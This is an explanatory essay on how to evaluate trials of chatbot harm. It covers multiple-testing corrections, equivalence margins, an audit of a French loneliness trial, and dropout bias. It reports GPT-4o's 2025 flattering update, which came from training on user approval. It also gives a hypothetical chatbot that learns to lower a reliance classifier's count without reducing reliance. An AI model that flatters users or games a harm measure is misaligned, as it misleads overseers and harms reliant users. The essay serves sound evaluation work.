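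The *Romano–Wolf* correction accounts for how closely the outcomes are correlated. Researchers draw thousands of new samples from their own data in a way that removes any real effect, and record the largest test statistic among all the outcomes in each sample. An outcome counts as significant if its statistic in the original data is larger than 95% of these recorded values. The researchers then set aside the significant outcomes and repeat the procedure with the rest. Because the new samples preserve the correlations, adding a question that measures nearly the same thing as another barely raises the threshold for significance.

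A looser approach is to control the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. Kirk and colleagues did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. If researchers hold the rate at 5% and report 40 significant results, about two of them could be false. Results close to the threshold are the most likely to be false. For example, people relied on the warm AI slightly more than on the cold one (2.7 points out of 100, corrected p = 0.042). The difference in how well understood people felt (10.3 points, p < 0.001) is much less likely to be false.

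Correcting for the number of outcomes tested matters most when a result only just reaches significance. In the deactivation study, Zhao and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the reduction in loneliness. If that figure is uncorrected, a Bonferroni correction for just two outcomes would raise it to 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. That would be a reason to want a second study, though it wouldn't make the finding wrong.

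Correcting for multiple outcomes can make a study miss real harm. With ten outcomes and Bonferroni's threshold, the invented trial's chance of detecting a real worsening of 0.10 SD drops from 81% to 51%. A company that wanted a reassuring result could add seven irrelevant outcomes to three important ones and then correct for all ten. Investigators should therefore choose a few outcomes that matter, group them in advance, and correct within the groups.

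### Ruling out harm

An ordinary test can't show that a chatbot is safe, because a small or sloppy trial will also find no significant harm. An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The investigators decide in advance on a *margin*, the smallest harm that would matter, and start from the assumption that the chatbot does at least that much harm. They can call it acceptable only if the data rule this out. (When only harm matters and not benefit, statisticians call it a *non-inferiority* test.)

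The investigators check whether the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of the margin, which is 0.10 SD in this table. The first three rows use the invented trial's 1,600 people per group, and the last uses 10,000 per group.

| Estimated worsening | 95% interval | Significant harm? | Harm of 0.10 SD ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 SD | −0.05 to 0.09 | No | Yes |
| 0.05 SD | −0.02 to 0.12 | No | No |
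| 0.08 SD | 0.01 to 0.15 | Yes | No |
| 0.05 SD (larger trial) | 0.02 to 0.08 | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary reporting gets the second row wrong. "No significant harm" makes it sound like the first row, but the trial hasn't ruled out a harm that the investigators said would matter. In the last row, the chatbot harms people on average, but by less than the margin.

With equivalence tests, a company can no longer get a reassuring result by running a tiny trial. With 100 people per group, the confidence interval extends 0.28 SD either side of the estimate, so the estimate would have to show a benefit of more than 0.18 SD for the chatbot to pass.

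Researchers can make a chatbot easier to pass as safe by choosing a lenient margin. If the chatbot is harmless, a trial needs 1,568 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a harm of 0.10 SD, but only 175 for a harm of 0.30 SD. Choosing the margin after seeing the confidence interval is worse, because researchers can always pick a number just beyond the end of it. The margin should depend on how many people use the product. If 10% of users would be above a depression cut-off anyway, a shift of 0.10 SD puts about 19,000 more people above it for every million users, so a margin of 0.10 SD may be too lenient for a popular chatbot.

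Some kinds of bad measurement also make it easier for a harmful chatbot to pass an equivalence test, because noise and participants ignoring their instructions shrink the measured effect. The investigators should therefore show that their scale has detected changes of this size before, and that most participants did as they were asked. Even then, showing that the average effect is within the margin does almost nothing to rule out serious harm to a few users.

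### Tuning the chatbot to the measure

Researchers can steer a result through their choice of measures, and a company can steer it by changing the chatbot until it scores well. These changes may improve the score without improving users' lives.

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it withdrew the previous week's GPT‑4o update because the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

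OpenAI tested the update before release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI told its testers to look at tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users had rated it well in live comparisons with the old version.

Those comparisons were very unlikely to reveal the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval and then used their approval to decide whether the training had worked. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval, and OpenAI gave it less weight than the ratings.

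OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is an improvement, since Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions overstate how much people will later like a warm chatbot. But long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and somebody can be satisfied for a year with a companion that has gradually replaced their friends.

Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The scores rose by about 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Training on users' approval could explain the rise, but the scores can't show its cause.

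The same thing can happen with a measure of harm. Suppose a company has 10,000 users, of whom 500 rely on its chatbot in a harmful way. It uses a classifier to flag users who send messages such as "you're the only one I can talk to". At first, 60% of the reliant users send such messages, and the classifier also wrongly flags 1% of the others. The company then trains the chatbot to reduce the number of flags. The chatbot learns to answer such messages with a stock reminder that it is only software. This irritates users, and they stop sending them.

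| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users who rely on the chatbot harmfully | 500 | 500 |
| Reliant users the classifier flags | 300 | 100 |
| Other users it flags | 95 | 95 |
| **Flagged users** | **395 (4.0%)** | **195 (2.0%)** |

The company could announce that it had halved signs of reliance, even though just as many people relied on the chatbot as before. Training the chatbot to avoid pet names would similarly lower the count from a classifier that looks for them in its replies. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever lowers the count, and a chatbot can usually learn to change the wording of a conversation more easily than it can learn to change a user's life.

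The best protection is *held-back measures*, which are outcomes that the people training the chatbot never see and so can't use to choose between versions. In the example, staff could interview 1,000 unflagged users before and after the change. They would find about 21 reliant users the first time and 41 the second, which would show that more reliant users were going unflagged. Questions about sleep, or about failed attempts to cut down, would also show that nothing had improved.

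A held-back measure becomes a less reliable check each time it is used to choose between versions of a chatbot. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions on 1,600 users each and keeps the one with the best wellbeing score on that measure. The winner will beat the average by about 0.05 SD through luck alone, so the company needs fresh users or a new measure to find out whether the gain is real.

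People outside the company also need to be able to check its findings. The programmer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin". He later praised the fuller explanation that followed, comparing it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). But outsiders learned of the problem because users noticed the flattery and OpenAI then chose to explain it. A slow rise in loneliness would be harder to notice. Independent researchers could write their analysis in advance and have the company run it on its logs and return only totals. This would protect users' privacy, but the researchers would also need to be able to check that the company ran the analysis on all the relevant data.

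### An audit of the French trial

Comparing a paper with its registered plan takes an hour or two and requires little knowledge of statistics. The French trial is good practice because its plan is detailed and its conclusion, that daily personal chats with AI leave people lonelier, has received a lot of attention.

The first check is whether a study was registered before its data were collected. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) registered the trial in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* on 3 January 2026, and the daily conversations were due to begin on 26 January. They had already run a pilot with 1,000 people. Researchers may be tempted to favour outcomes that happened to move in a pilot, but one of that size would detect a difference of 0.10 SD only about a third of the time, so they could not have learned much from it about which outcomes to choose.

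In their plan, Fréget and colleagues sort the outcomes into three families and promise a Romano–Wolf correction within each. Only the first family is primary. The table compares the plan with the paper's abstract and Osmonbekov's Fortune article.

| Outcome in the plan | Family | In the abstract? | In Fortune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Wellbeing (primary) | Yes | Yes |
| Loneliness, on two measures | Wellbeing (primary) | Yes, without saying which | Yes, without saying which |
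| Depression yesterday | Wellbeing (primary) | Yes | Yes |
| Happiness yesterday | Wellbeing (primary) | No | No |
| Satisfaction with partner, family and friends | Relationships | No | No |
| Having somebody to rely on | Relationships | No | No |
| Dinners alone | Social contact | Yes | As "meals" |
| Lunches alone | Social contact | No | As "meals" |
| Meetings with friends or relatives | Social contact | No | As less time together |

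The main primary outcomes in the abstract match the plan, and everything the abstract reports was planned. This makes it unlikely that the headline finding is explained by outcome switching, in which researchers quietly replace a planned outcome with a more favourable one. An abstract has room for only a few results, so the planned outcomes it leaves out aren't evidence of wrongdoing and can be checked in the paper's tables.

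Happiness is the most important gap because it is a primary outcome. If it didn't change, the finding on loneliness would still stand, but the effects would be less uniform than Fréget and colleagues suggest in the abstract, where they call them "consistently adverse across outcome categories". That could be true of the categories even if some outcomes within them showed no effect.

The plan lists lunches, dinners and meetings as separate secondary outcomes, but its passage on multiple testing refers to "meals eaten alone", which could mean lunches and dinners together. Prati and Senik also counted both meals in their work on shared eating. There is a reasonable case for counting dinners alone, since many people's jobs determine where they eat lunch, but the plan doesn't include it. With three independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance that at least one looks significantly worse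 is about 7%. The Romano–Wolf correction adjusts for this, so a reader should check whether the result for dinners is still significant after the correction.

Fortune's wording goes slightly beyond what the researchers measured. They asked how many times people had met friends or relatives in the past week, and someone can meet people less often but for longer each time.

The plan describes the measures in both surveys as identical, but the survey form, *Questionnaire*, shows that the three UCLA loneliness questions have no time period in the first survey and cover the past two weeks in the second. Both groups got the same wording each time, so this doesn't bias the comparison between them. However, it makes changes in either group's score over the month hard to interpret.

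The order of the questions is more of a concern. In the first survey, people rated their life and loneliness before answering any questions about AI. In the second, the AI questions came first, including one about chatting with AI when nobody else is available. People who had just spent a month doing that had more to recall when they reached the loneliness questions. This could have raised their loneliness ratings a little, or made it easier to guess what the study was about. The results for meals and meetings are less open to this effect, which is another reason to want all three results.

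The subgroup analysis is the weakest part of the plan. The plan lists five characteristics that might change the effect, such as age and baseline loneliness. Testing each on the five primary measures makes 25 tests, of which about one should be significant by chance, and the plan describes no correction for this. A claim that chatbots harm young single people in particular would need support from a second trial.

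Fortune reports 12,365 participants, although the plan was to recruit 10,000. Extra participants are a problem if researchers keep checking the results and recruiting until they like what they see. That is implausible here because, under the planned timetable, everyone had to start within a few days for the 28 days of chatting to end by 28 February.

### Whether registration and guidelines work

Selective reporting has been a known problem in medicine for decades. An-Wen Chan and colleagues (2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials approved in Denmark with the published papers. In 62% of the trials, researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. The papers incompletely reported about 65% of harm outcomes and 50% of benefit outcomes. When Chan's team asked the researchers about unreported outcomes, most of those who replied denied that there were any.

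Registration makes such changes visible and may discourage them. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, when public registration began, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Afterwards, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed in the same years, including the standard of ordinary care, so registration probably isn't the only cause. Still, it is hard to think of another change that would account for so large a drop.

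Registration does little if nobody compares the registered plan with the published paper. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found misreported outcomes in 58. They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

SPIRIT-Outcomes, a guideline for trial protocols, calls for researchers to justify the primary outcome, state what change in it would matter to participants, and explain how they will handle multiple tests. CONSORT Harms, a guideline for reporting finished trials, calls for them to describe how they looked for harms and give the results for each group. Readers should then be able to tell easily whether a trial asked everyone the same questions or relied on users to complain. Neither guideline forces researchers to choose a good outcome, but a company would find it awkward to give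 written reasons for choosing a two-week trial of healthy volunteers.

The evidence is stronger for *blinded assessors*, who judge participants without knowing their group. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2013) pooled trials in which both a blinded and an unblinded assessor had rated the same outcome on a subjective scale. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by about 68% on average. In a chatbot trial, an unblinded interviewer who has read about AI psychosis could exaggerate harm instead. Blinding the interviewer prevents this, but it doesn't help with questionnaires that participants fill in themselves.

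### People who leave because the chatbot harmed them

None of these safeguards helps when the users a chatbot has harmed drop out of the trial. Someone the chatbot has upset may delete the app and ignore the researchers' emails, and the results will then make the group look healthier than it is.

Fréget and colleagues planned to analyse people who completed both surveys, and to check whether more people dropped out of one group. Their pilot found no such difference. Equal dropout is only partly reassuring, because people in each group may leave for different reasons. If 10% of each group drop out, but those in the comparison group leave because they are bored and those in the chatbot group leave because they feel worse, the comparison will still be biased.

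They also planned to use *Lee bounds*, a method the economist David Lee introduced in a 2009 article. Suppose that in the invented trial 1,440 people in the comparison group answer on day 28, but only 1,360 in the chatbot group. The investigators remove the 80 loneliest people from the comparison group and calculate the difference in loneliness between the groups. Then they put those people back, remove the 80 least lonely, and recalculate. The two results mark the range of possible effects. In this example they are about 0.12 SD either side of the original estimate, so a gap of five percentage points in dropout is enough to hide the whole effect the trial was designed to find.

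Lee bounds describe the effect only on people who would have answered whichever group they were in. They exclude users who left because the chatbot harmed them, however wide the bounds are. Filling in missing scores with an average is no better, since it assumes that these people are doing about as well as everyone else.

The only real remedy for missing participants is to find them. Investigators can trace just a random quarter of them, by telephone, through a relative or in health records, and count each person they find four times.

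| | Chatbot group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Answered on day 28 | 1,360 | 1,440 |
| Much worse among those who answered | 27 (2.0%) | 29 (2.0%) |
| Missing people traced | 60 of 240 | 40 of 160 |
| Much worse among those traced | 9 | 2 |
| **Estimated total much worse** | **63 (3.9%)** | **37 (2.3%)** |

The questionnaires suggest that the chatbot is harmless, but the results after a hundred successful phone calls suggest that it leaves about one extra user in 60 much worse off. This second estimate addresses the right question, though it is rough because it rests on only 11 people.

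### A checklist for readers

1. Did the researchers register a plan before they had any results, and do its primary outcomes match those in the paper's tables?
2. How many outcomes, time points and subgroups did they test, and how did they correct for this?
3. What did they compare the chatbot with? If it was another chatbot, the study can't show that either is safe.
4. Could the scale, the follow-up period and the participants have revealed the harm in question?
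5. If the claim is "no harm", how large a harm does the confidence interval rule out, and did anyone fix a margin beforehand?
6. If the claim is harm, does the scale count ordinary use as a symptom, or did the cases come from publicity?
7. Has the company used this measure to train the chatbot or to choose between versions?
8. How many people left each group, and did anybody find out what had happened to them?
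9. Can researchers outside the team or company check the data?
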